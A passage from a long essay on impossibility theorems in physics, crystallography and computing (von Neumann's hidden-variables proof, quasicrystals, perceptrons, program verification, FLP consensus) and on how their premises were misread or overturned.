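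Von Neumann's own proof was longer and more general. Golub and Lamoreaux go through its steps in *Hidden Variables* (2024). Von Neumann first showed that additivity, together with assumptions about how matrices or other operators represent physical quantities, leads to the usual quantum formula for averages. He then considered whether a system is in a given state, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If hidden variables fix the answer, the average must be exactly 0 or exactly 1. But according to the formula, the average changes smoothly as one state is gradually turned into another, so it cannot jump between 0 and 1. It must be 0 for every state or 1 for every state, which would put the system in no state at all or in several mutually exclusive states at once.

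Von Neumann concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for any description other than a statistical one to be possible.

### Hermann's objection

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, found the weak point in von Neumann's proof almost immediately. She sympathised with Kant's view that science presupposes a cause for every event, and wanted to know whether quantum mechanics had refuted it. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) describes a manuscript she sent to several leading physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who replied for Niels Bohr, conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables, but thought there were strong physical reasons against them.

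Hermann published her objection in 1935. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, quote her as writing that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with the additivity of averages. The rules of quantum mechanics guarantee additivity for a collection of particles that share the same wave function, the standard description of a quantum state. But if some undiscovered feature divides this collection into smaller groups, nothing guarantees additivity within each group. According to Hermann, anyone who assumes it there has already assumed that no undiscovered feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove.

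*Grete Hermann* (2008) reports that physicists almost completely ignored this refutation for nearly thirty years. Dieks gives ordinary reasons for the neglect. Hermann's essay appeared in a little-known series devoted to a school of Kantian philosophy, and the four-page summary she wrote for a major science journal did not mention von Neumann, so a physicist who read only the summary would have had no reason to think she had refuted anything. She had also concluded, after long discussions with Werner Heisenberg, that looking for hidden variables was pointless, because quantum mechanics already lets physicists identify the causes of an event after it has happened. These reasons don't explain why Bohr, Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker, who had taken her manuscript seriously in 1933, stayed silent.

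### Bohm's theory and its reception

In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics. Every particle in it has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion.

Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, uses one of Bohm's examples to show how Bohm's theory avoids von Neumann's theorem. A particle in a closed box can be at rest even though quantum mechanics assigns it a high energy. When an experimenter measures its momentum, the measurement changes the guiding wave, and the wave sets the particle moving. The result is one of two opposite values, each with probability one half, as quantum mechanics predicts. But the particle had neither momentum before the measurement. If measurements do not simply reveal what was already there, the results of different possible measurements on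 the same particle need not add up.

Bohm had studied von Neumann's proof closely and wrote that it covered an "excessively narrow" class of hidden variables. The French physicist Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a similar theory in the 1920s, admitted that he had overestimated the theorem. Others told Bohm that von Neumann accepted the new theory as consistent.

Albert Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg all disliked Bohm's theory, partly because of the particle at rest. Pauli also called it an "uncashable check", because it made no new testable predictions. That is a fair complaint about a new physical theory, but it does not support the claim that no hidden-variable theory can reproduce quantum mechanics. To refute that claim, Bohm needed only a hidden-variable theory that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

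Some physicists continued to rely on the proof. In 1963 Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described it as an "early and rather decisive answer" to the question of hidden variables.

### Bell's analysis

Bohm's papers convinced John Bell, a physicist from Belfast, that something was wrong with von Neumann's proof before he could read it. Bell did not know German, and the book did not appear in English until 1955. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, made Hermann's objection again without knowing of her work. Additivity, he wrote, is a peculiar property of quantum states. A hidden-variable theory has to reproduce it on average over the hidden variables, but there is no reason to demand it for each set of hidden values.

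Bell added a small model in which anyone can check this. Each particle carries a hidden number between −½ and ½, all values being equally likely, and a rule turns this number into a definite result for every direction of spin. If all the particles start with spin +1 along x, the rule divides them into three groups:

| Share of particles | Spin along x | Spin along y | Sum, measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
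| 50% | +1 | +1 | +√2 |
| 35.4% | +1 | −1 | +√2 |
| 14.6% | +1 | −1 | −√2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column does not equal the sum of the previous two for any of the three groups, but the averages add up exactly as quantum mechanics requires. This example was enough to show that von Neumann's argument did not exclude hidden variables, though Bell did not offer it as serious physics.

Bell then examined a stronger theorem, which Andrew Gleason had proved in 1957. It requires additivity only for quantities an experimenter can measure together, and it still seems to rule out hidden variables for any system more complicated than a single spin. Bell found that this argument, too, depended on an unstated assumption: that the result of measuring one quantity does not depend on which others the experimenter measures with it. In separate work, he proved that any hidden-variable theory that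 agrees with quantum mechanics must let distant events influence one another, as Bohm's does.

Von Neumann's theorem failed because a modelling premise was false, which is one of the three ways a theorem can lose its force. *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* likewise accepts the mathematics and places the flaw in the step from the theorem to its conclusion about hidden variables. Hermann explained the flaw in 1935, three years after von Neumann's book, but physicists had no counterexample until Bohm's theory in 1952 and no widely read explanation until 1966. Bohm's theory did the most to bring about the correction because it gave Bell a reason to look for the mistake.

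### Whether von Neumann was misread

Bell later called the proof "foolish". Bub argues that Bell misread it, and that von Neumann intended additivity as a definition. Nobody can measure spin along x and along y together, so it is not obvious what their sum means. Von Neumann remarked that his premise characterises such sums only "in an implicit way". On Bub's reading, the sum is by definition whatever quantity has an average equal to the sum of the two averages. In a hidden-variable theory, that quantity would be 2, 0 or −2 for each particle. An experimenter who turns the magnet halfway between x and y always gets ±√2, so must be measuring a different quantity. On this reading, the theorem shows that hidden-variable theories must break the usual link between physical quantities and operators, as Bohm's theory does.

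Dieks agrees and points out that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every possible hidden variable. In his book, von Neumann calls it an exaggeration to say that causality is finished.

Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, by adding the operators. Additivity is then a further claim about the world, and it can be false for groups of particles with the same hidden values without changing any quantum prediction. Von Neumann considered giving up only the assumptions about operators, and seems to have overlooked that he could give up additivity.

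Golub and Lamoreaux put some of the blame on the English translation, in which von Neumann promises to "prove" something about hidden variables where the German verb, *prüfen*, means "to examine". They concede that Hermann probably read the German. The translation also dates from 1955, so it cannot explain what physicists believed in the 1930s.

Critics and defenders of von Neumann's proof agree that the theorem is valid and does not rule out Bohm's theory, so they disagree mainly about what von Neumann meant. He was more careful than Bell allowed. But he also wrote that there was "no reason and no excuse" to go on talking about causality in nature, and few readers of his phrase "objectively false" would have expected a theory like Bohm's, which reproduces every prediction of quantum mechanics. Even if Bub is right, the theorem proves much less than Jauch and Piron thought. Bub defended the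 proof again in *How can it be like that?* (2023), while acknowledging that the consensus is against it.

It is also uncertain how much research the proof prevented. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) cites it as a valid result that became dogma because of hidden assumptions. But de Broglie's theory had met strong objections at a 1927 conference, five years before the book, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1944 that logic did not rule out a return to determinism. Many physicists had other reasons for ignoring hidden variables and might have ignored them without the theorem.

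### Why crystals could not have fivefold symmetry

The theorem about crystals is much simpler, and nobody disputes it. In the traditional definition, the atoms of a crystal form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, like wallpaper. A pattern has fivefold symmetry if it looks the same after a fifth of a turn, sixfold if it looks the same after a sixth, and so on. The theorem is that a repeating pattern can have only two-, three-, four- or sixfold symmetry.

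To prove it for a flat pattern, choose two steps, a and b, such that every point of the lattice can be reached from any other by a whole number of each. A rotation through an angle θ that leaves the lattice unchanged must turn each of these steps into another step between lattice points:

a → pa + qb

b → ra + sb

Here p, q, r and s are whole numbers. The sum p + s is called the trace of the rotation, and it must also be a whole number. The trace does not depend on which pair of steps we use to describe the rotation. If we use two perpendicular steps of equal length instead, the rotation becomes

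x → x cos θ + y sin θ

y → −x sin θ + y cos θ

and its trace is 2 cos θ. So 2 cos θ must be a whole number. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which leaves only −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the corresponding angles are 180°, 120°, 90°, 60° and 0°. The first four give two-, three-, four- and sixfold symmetry, and the last is no rotation at all. Fivefold symmetry would need 2 cos 72°, which is about 0.618, and tenfold symmetry would need 2 cos 36°, about 1.618. In three dimensions the trace is 1 + 2 cos θ, so the same angles survive.

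Crystallographers study the arrangement of atoms by sending X-rays or electrons through a material. If the atoms are well ordered, the scattered waves reinforce one another in certain directions and produce a pattern of sharp spots. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* explains that crystallographers believed only a repeating lattice was orderly enough to do this. Because the theorem rules out tenfold symmetry for such a lattice, they concluded that a pattern of sharp spots could not have it.

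The belief about sharp spots was not part of the theorem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) traces the assumption that order requires repetition to 1784, when René-Just Haüy showed that stacks of identical blocks could explain the outer shapes of crystals. There were warnings as early as 1927, when a study of cold-worked metals pointed to distortions that did not fit the lattice's repeat, but crystallographers could still treat such materials as distorted ordinary crystals.

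### Shechtman's alloy

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli scientist on leave at the US National Bureau of Standards, examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese in an electron microscope. He saw rings of ten sharp spots and wrote "10 Fold???" in his notebook.

The obvious explanation was twinning, in which ordinary crystals grow together at an angle and produce a misleading pattern. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011) describes how Shechtman looked for twins and found no sign of them. By turning the sample, he found that the alloy itself had fivefold symmetry, with axes arranged like those of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces.

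Shechtman's colleagues were not persuaded. The head of the laboratory gave him a crystallography textbook, and Shechtman recalled that his boss eventually asked him to leave the research group. In the summer of 1984 he and Ilan Blech, a colleague from Israel, sent a paper to the *Journal of Applied Physics*, which rejected it at once. The stated reason, according to *Quasicrystal discovery bags 2011 chemistry Nobel* (Banks, 2011), was that it would not interest the journal's physicist readers. Shechtman then turned to John Cahn, the physicist who had brought him to the Bureau, and Cahn consulted the French crystallographer Denis Gratias, who thought the experiments were sound. The four published the result in *Physical Review Letters* in November 1984.

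Five weeks later, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published an explanation. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose had found two tiles that cover a plane in an orderly pattern that never repeats. The crystallographer Alan Mackay had placed circles at the corners of such a tiling, shone light through them, and got a ring of ten bright spots. Steinhardt, who already knew of Mackay's experiment, saw Shechtman's paper while it was under review and recognised the same pattern of spots. Levine and Steinhardt called the new materials quasicrystals.

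A row of long and short gaps can be ordered without repeating. The row starts as one long gap, L, and at each stage every L becomes LS and every S becomes L. This gives L, LS, LSL, LSLLS, LSLLSLSL and so on. This fixed rule determines the whole row, but the row never repeats, because the ratio of long gaps to short ones approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. If the row repeated, the ratio could be found by counting the long and short gaps in a single repeat, so it would be a ratio of whole numbers.

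### Opposition and acceptance

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, was the best-known opponent. Popular Science's *Chemist Once Accused of 'Quasi-Science' Wins Nobel For Quasicrystal Discovery* (2011) repeats a remark he reportedly made at a conference: "There is no such thing as quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists." Other critics distrusted electron microscopes because they were less precise than X-rays. In the *Transcript from an interview with Dan Shechtman*, Shechtman agrees that they were less precise but says nobody needed the extra precision to see the symmetry.

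It was reasonable at first to suspect twinning, as it was to suspect a measuring error in Newman's tests. But the evidence that crystals always repeat was weaker than the evidence for conservation of energy, because crystallographers had been explaining away the exceptions. After Shechtman's paper appeared, many of them remembered seeing similar patterns and attributing them to twinning. They went back to their old notes, and materials with eightfold and twelvefold symmetry soon followed. In 1987 researchers made the first stable icosahedral quasicrystals, which could grow large enough for detailed study.

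Shechtman's own account is milder than some of the later ones. He said in Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman* that he had an unpleasant year and a half, that the response was enormous once he had published, and that Pauling was the one critic who remained.

The theorem about repeating lattices still holds, but the modelling premise that every solid with a sharp diffraction pattern has such a lattice turned out to be false. That premise had lasted about two centuries, yet Shechtman published his observation within two and a half years of making it, and most of the resistance faded soon afterwards. Hermann had offered physicists an objection to a proof but no alternative theory, whereas Shechtman had a pattern that other laboratories could reproduce and, within weeks of publication, a model of how atoms could produce it was also available.

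After Shechtman's discovery, crystallographers changed the definition of a crystal, which had traditionally required a repeating pattern. In a report for 1991, a commission of the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) defined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning one with sharp spots. Crystallographers could have saved the old rule by keeping the traditional definition and declaring that Shechtman's alloy was not a crystal. The rule would then have been true by definition, but they could no longer have used it to predict which diffraction patterns to expect. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

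The new definition was hard to teach, because students find a repeating pattern easier to picture than a diffraction diagram. In *Change to the definition of "crystal" in the IUCr Online Dictionary*, Brock describes how the union's nomenclature commission added a second version in March 2021, based on the long-range order of the atoms themselves. All 39 members who voted approved it, though they generally agreed it was only an interim solution.

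## Impossibility claims in computing: neural networks, program verification and consensus

Computer scientists, like geometers, choose the definitions in their theorems, but people can be wrong about whether a definition fits the programs and machines they care about.

### What no program can decide

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever. If H answers no, D stops. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H answers that D will loop forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

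In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program R could detect such a property, and suppose that programs that never stop lack it. (If they have it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let A be any program that has the property. To find out whether a program p stops on input x, one could write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then does whatever A does. If p stops, the new program behaves exactly like A, so it has the property. If p runs forever, so does the new program, so it lacks the property. R could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which Turing had proved impossible.

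Both theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program works. For example, a program that prints one word and does nothing else will clearly stop. A checking tool can also avoid the theorems' limits by sometimes answering "don't know" or by rejecting some correct programs. Programmers can also use a restricted language. If every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, and programs cannot call themselves, every program in the language stops.

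In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) credits Turing with proving a small program correct in 1948, twelve years after his halting theorem. People have cited the two theorems to argue that software cannot be checked and, more recently, that AI cannot be aligned, but they also need an argument that the particular program cannot be checked.

### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

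In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, an early neural network. His Mark 1 machine had a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors connected to 512 association units, which were connected to eight output units. Each output unit multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of these weights performs a task, his training rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

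For some tasks, no setting of the weights and threshold works. The simplest is "exclusive or" (XOR), where a unit with two on-off inputs must fire if exactly one of them is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so t is at least 0. With only one input on, it must fire, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. With both on, it must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t. But adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is at least 0. No choice of weights and threshold therefore satisfies all four conditions.

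One extra unit solves the problem. Both inputs connect to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The extra "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. When both inputs are on, the output unit's total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

Neural network researchers knew by 1961 that single-layer networks could not compute some functions. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, cites a review from that year that used XOR as its example and explained that extra layers would remove the limitation. The review added that nobody had a general method for training those layers.

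In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied machines in which each association unit can compute any function of the retina points it is connected to, but may be connected to only some of them. They proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of lit points is odd only if at least one unit is connected to every point on the retina.

To see why, suppose that no unit is connected to more than k points. Any function of k on-off points is a polynomial of degree at most k, so the output unit's total is also a polynomial of degree at most k. Rearranging the points does not change whether the number of lit points is odd, so we can average the total over all rearrangements. The average is still a polynomial of degree at most k, but it depends only on how many points are lit. It must be below the threshold for 0 lit points, above it for 1, below it for 2, and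 so on up to all n points, so it crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must be at least n.

Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would each need input from many hundreds of points. They also noted that an ordinary computer program does both tasks easily.

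David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block noted that it is almost impossible to tell them apart by eye. This is a good reply if the perceptron is meant as a model of human vision, but a weaker one if it is meant as a practical machine. Block also complained that the book treated the simplest perceptron as the final product, when Rosenblatt's group regarded it as a first step towards networks with several layers.

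*Perceptrons* contains no theorem about multilayer networks. Minsky and Papert called it an important research problem to explain or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might yet discover a powerful theorem about how such networks learn.

### How people read the book

Many people took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Minsky later told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert wrote in 1988 that the field had appropriated their work as proof that neural nets were "universally bad". His *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert website, describes the standard history as a romantic story, like a fairy tale, in which he has been assigned a part.

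Olazaran interviewed many of those involved and found that most of the damage came before the book. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly failed to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. By about 1966 it had moved on to adaptive antennas, where the same training rule worked. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had made no progress on the same training problem and was running out of money for its neural network machine. Around 1966 it switched to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in symbols and rules, and began work on a mobile robot.

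Rosenblatt carried on, but could not get money for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which was Rosenblatt's main funder, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited its support to research with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

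*Perceptrons* cannot have caused most of the loss of funding for neural networks, but its arguments, many of which had been circulating since the mid-1960s, may have contributed. Minsky had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute, and Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had been driven partly by seeing funding go to misleading work in the field.

In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributes the official reading of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI, which had the money and the authority. The thesis goes further and denies that Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling. That is true of their guess about multilayer networks but not of their theorems, which hold regardless of who had funding. The thesis also gives too little weight to the failures at Stanford and elsewhere, since Widrow wanted multilayer networks to work and had every reason to keep trying. After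 a few groups had failed for a few years, an individual could reasonably try something else, but the whole field had poor grounds to conclude that nobody would succeed.

In the 1980s researchers succeeded in training multilayer networks with a method called backpropagation. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the error. Backpropagation has no general guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can settle on a poor set of weights, but it works well enough that developers train today's large language models with it. Its success does not contradict the theorem about odd and even numbers of points, which is still true.

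### The case against verifying programs

Verifying a program means proving that it does what its specification requires. In the 1970s some computer scientists hoped that such proofs would make software far more trustworthy. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. They based their argument on how people come to believe proofs, not on the halting theorem.

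They pointed out that mathematicians often publish proofs that are wrong, and that other mathematicians find the errors by discussing the proofs, rewriting them and using the results. In one of their examples, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results about the same object. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only when a third group produced another proof that supported the American result.

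De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would read a program verification. They imagined a 300-line program whose verification ran to 20,000 tedious lines. Changing one line of the program might mean starting the verification again. They therefore believed in "the basic impossibility of verifying any system large enough and flexible enough" for real work.

They also objected that a proof can only compare a program with a formal specification, while people's requirements are informal. Somebody has to translate those requirements into the specification, and no proof covers that step. Real specifications are also long and odd. The French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 rates of pay, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed, and could not recall any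 case where a proof of correctness would have been useful. Some of the errors the reader had met were in the specifications.

De Millo and colleagues considered whether a computer could do the verifying, and thought it could not. One reason was a result about a simple mathematical theory. A computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in that theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of protons. But this result, like the halting theorem, concerns a procedure that must handle every case. It does not show that a proof about any particular program must be long.

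They had a stronger argument when they pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system, although the field was young. They closed by asking colleagues not to treat verification as the only approach, but they did not ask anyone to stop working on it.

### Fetzer and the ten signatories

Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program Verification* (1988), published in the same magazine, *Communications of the ACM* (Association for Computing Machinery). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. We can prove things about an algorithm, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we can learn how a physical process will behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not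 even a theoretical possibility".

In March 1989 the magazine printed *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a protest by ten researchers, most of them known for work on verification or software reliability. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for publishing it. They accused him of attacking a goal that nobody held, since he had cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about hardware. They also pointed out that he was wrong to say that programs in assembly language do not lend themselves to verification, and argued that his reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

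Fetzer called the signatories "The Gang of Ten" and compared their attitude to that of religious zealots. He admitted that the sentence about assembly language might be literally false, but denied having concluded that verification was useless. He argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform. As evidence that people held this belief, he cited writings by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field.

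Hoare's 1969 paper supports both sides. He wrote that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text, which is the view Fetzer attacked. Later in the paper, he reached essentially the same conclusion as Fetzer, that even if the program, the compiler and the hardware design were all proved correct, confidence in the results would still depend on the reliability of the electronics.

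Peter Denning, the magazine's editor-in-chief, replied that it was better to publish all sides than to suppress an uncomfortable issue. He explained that Fetzer's article could have gone to the editor for dependable computing, but it went to Rob Kling, the editor for social aspects of computing, because its stated subject was verification and social processes. Kling obtained reviews from four well-known computer scientists and took Fetzer through four rounds of revision, which Denning considered more rigorous than ACM policy required. Denning printed other criticisms in the same issue, with Fetzer's response, and announced a special section on the best work in verification.

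Denning was right to defend publishing the article, and printing the replies was a better remedy than withdrawing it. The signatories still had a reasonable complaint about the reviewing. Denning did not say whether any of the four reviewers worked on verification, and a specialist would probably have caught the mistake about assembly language.

Some critics tried to refute Fetzer outright. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a counterexample a few lines long. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If everything satisfies the specification, a one-step proof shows that the program does too, even when it is running on a real machine. This refutes the bare statement that verification is impossible, but it does not address Fetzer's actual concern, because such a proof guarantees nothing that anyone would want to know.

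Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Engineers routinely apply theorems to physical things and test those things too. Paulson prefers a 1989 paper by Avra Cohn, a Cambridge colleague who had worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor. Cohn criticised exaggerated claims about what such proofs had established, but did not conclude that verification was impossible. Her paper was already on its way to publication during the dispute, so Fetzer cannot take credit for it.

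### What CompCert and seL4 proved

Two later projects did much of what De Millo and colleagues had thought impossible. CompCert, a compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, translates programs written in the language C into machine instructions. Its developers proved that the translation preserves the original program's behaviour. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires.

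The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and its proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. This is less than the 67 to 1 that De Millo and colleagues had imagined, but still far more than anyone would choose to read. People wrote the proof with the help of a program that checked every step, so a sceptic has to trust the checker and understand the statement it checked, but need not read the proof. De Millo and colleagues had considered people reading verifications and machines producing them unaided, but had overlooked the possibility of people writing proofs for a machine to check. They were right about the amount of work involved, which for seL4 was about twenty person-years, too much for most software.

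The proofs also have limits. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, some assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the project's leaders, what the team still tests. Klein's list includes the code that the proof assumes to be correct, versions of the kernel that it does not cover, and anything to do with speed and timing. The team also tests verified code to check that the specification describes what people intended. De Millo and colleagues pointed to this informal step in 1979, and no proof has removed it.

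Researchers who tested C compilers found bugs in CompCert too, in the parts that had no proof. Paulson says the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code. He is not neutral, since he created the proof-checking program that the seL4 team used, but the location of the CompCert bugs supports his claim.

Fetzer's conclusion still holds for both systems, but it has mattered less than he suggested. A proof cannot guarantee that a computer running seL4 will work correctly, because a chip can overheat. It can rule out a large class of mistakes that testing tends to miss, and narrow down where engineers need to look for the rest. A claim that a system is "verified" now needs to list its assumptions, a requirement that the signatories, Cohn and Fetzer would all have agreed with.

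### Agreement in an unreliable network

An impossibility theorem about computer networks had a very different reception. When a database stores its records on several computers, they must all agree whether to accept or discard each transaction. This is a case of the consensus problem, in which each computer (or "process") starts with a 0 or a 1 and all must settle on the same value. Both outcomes must be possible, which rules out the trivial solution of always picking 0.

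In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if even one process may crash. In such a network, there is no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a process may run, so a process that has heard nothing from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. The theorem holds even if every message eventually arrives, exactly once and undamaged. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the proof settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

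The proof assumes that some protocol always reaches a decision, and then constructs a run in which it never does. A state of the system is open if it can still lead to either value, depending on the order of events. At least one starting state must be open. Otherwise some sets of starting values would always lead to 0 and others to 1, and if we turned a set of the first kind into one of the second by changing one process's value at a time, one of those changes would switch the decision. But if the process whose value changed had crashed at the very start, the others could not know its value, so they would have to decide the same way in both cases.

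The timing of message delivery can then keep the system open. Fischer and colleagues show that any waiting message can be delayed so that the system is still open after it arrives. Otherwise, there would be two states, one step apart, where delivering the message fixes the decision at 0 in one and at 1 in the other.

If the step between the two states belongs to a different process from the one receiving the message, the step and the delivery can happen in either order with the same result, so their order cannot change the decision. If both belong to the same process and it stops responding, the others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But it may only be slow, and when it resumes it can still take the route to 0 or the route to 1, one of which contradicts the others' decision.

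Repeating this for each message in turn produces a run in which every process keeps working and every message arrives, but no process ever decides. The protocol fails because the processes have to allow for crashes that they cannot distinguish from delays.

### Keeping the theorem and changing a premise

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not show that such problems "cannot be 'solved' in practice", and suggested either making more realistic assumptions about timing or setting a less demanding goal. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of the processes are running at the start and none of those crashes later. They had presented the theorem at a conference in 1983, and by the time the journal published it, others had made progress in both directions.

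One way to relax the goal is to require a decision with probability 1 instead of in every possible run. In Michael Ben-Or's 1983 protocol, a process that sees no clear support for either value flips a coin and tries again. The coins may split the vote many times, but the probability that they do so forever is zero. The theorem does not apply because the protocol is not deterministic.

Others changed the premise about timing. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Larry Stockmeyer and Nancy Lynch, who had helped prove the impossibility theorem, studied networks in which messages start arriving within some time limit after an unknown delay. A protocol for such a network can be designed never to produce two different decisions, however unreliable the network is, and to reach a decision once messages start arriving on time. Leslie Lamport's Paxos, now used in many large computer systems, makes the same compromise.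 It may stall during a bad enough network failure, but it will not record a transaction as both accepted and discarded.

In the 1990s Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg added a failure detector, a component that guesses which processes have crashed and can be wrong repeatedly. Agreement is possible if a majority of processes keep working and the detector eventually suspects every crashed process and stops suspecting at least one working process. The 1985 theorem implies that nobody can build such a detector for a fully asynchronous network. Real detectors use time limits, so they depend on the network being reasonably prompt most of the time.

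The theorem was useful to these designers because it showed that any protocol said to provide every guarantee must contain a mistake or a hidden assumption. They could still choose which guarantee to give up. Most chose to risk a delay, since a database that pauses does less harm than one that returns contradictory data.

Minsky and Papert stated their premises as exactly as Fischer and colleagues did. But on multilayer networks, the question that mattered most to other researchers, they had only a guess, and many readers trusted it as much as the theorems printed around it. Someone discouraged by perceptrons in 1969 could also move to symbolic AI, which had better funding and quicker results. Companies, however, already depended on protocols for agreeing on transactions when Fischer and colleagues proved that every asynchronous one had a period when a single delay could stop it. The companies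 could not give up on agreement, so they had a strong reason to find out which premise they could change.

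## Claimed proofs, journal rules and machine checking, up to 2026

Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that he could prove that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If he had a proof, it has not survived. Amateurs who later sent in proofs of this impossibility claim, known as Fermat's last theorem, were trying to prove something true, unlike the circle-squarers. Paul Wolfskehl, a German mathematician who died in 1906, left 100,000 marks for the first person to prove the theorem.

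The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen, which ran the competition, announced in 1908 that it would consider only printed proofs, not manuscripts, and would wait at least two years after publication before paying the prize. These terms should have spared its members most of the work, but the Society still recorded 621 attempts in the first year, about twice as many as the Paris Academy had received on squaring the circle in ninety years.

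Edmund Landau, a professor at Göttingen, had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave them to students to fill in. The cards took him little time but showed authors where to find the error, which d'Alembert's curtest rejections had not done. Andrew Wiles collected the prize in 1997, two years after his proof appeared.

### Limits on papers about P versus NP

Computer scientists get similar submissions about whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input size in steps. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because an algorithm can easily check whether given values satisfy every clause of a formula. It is also "NP-complete", which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT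 would yield one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

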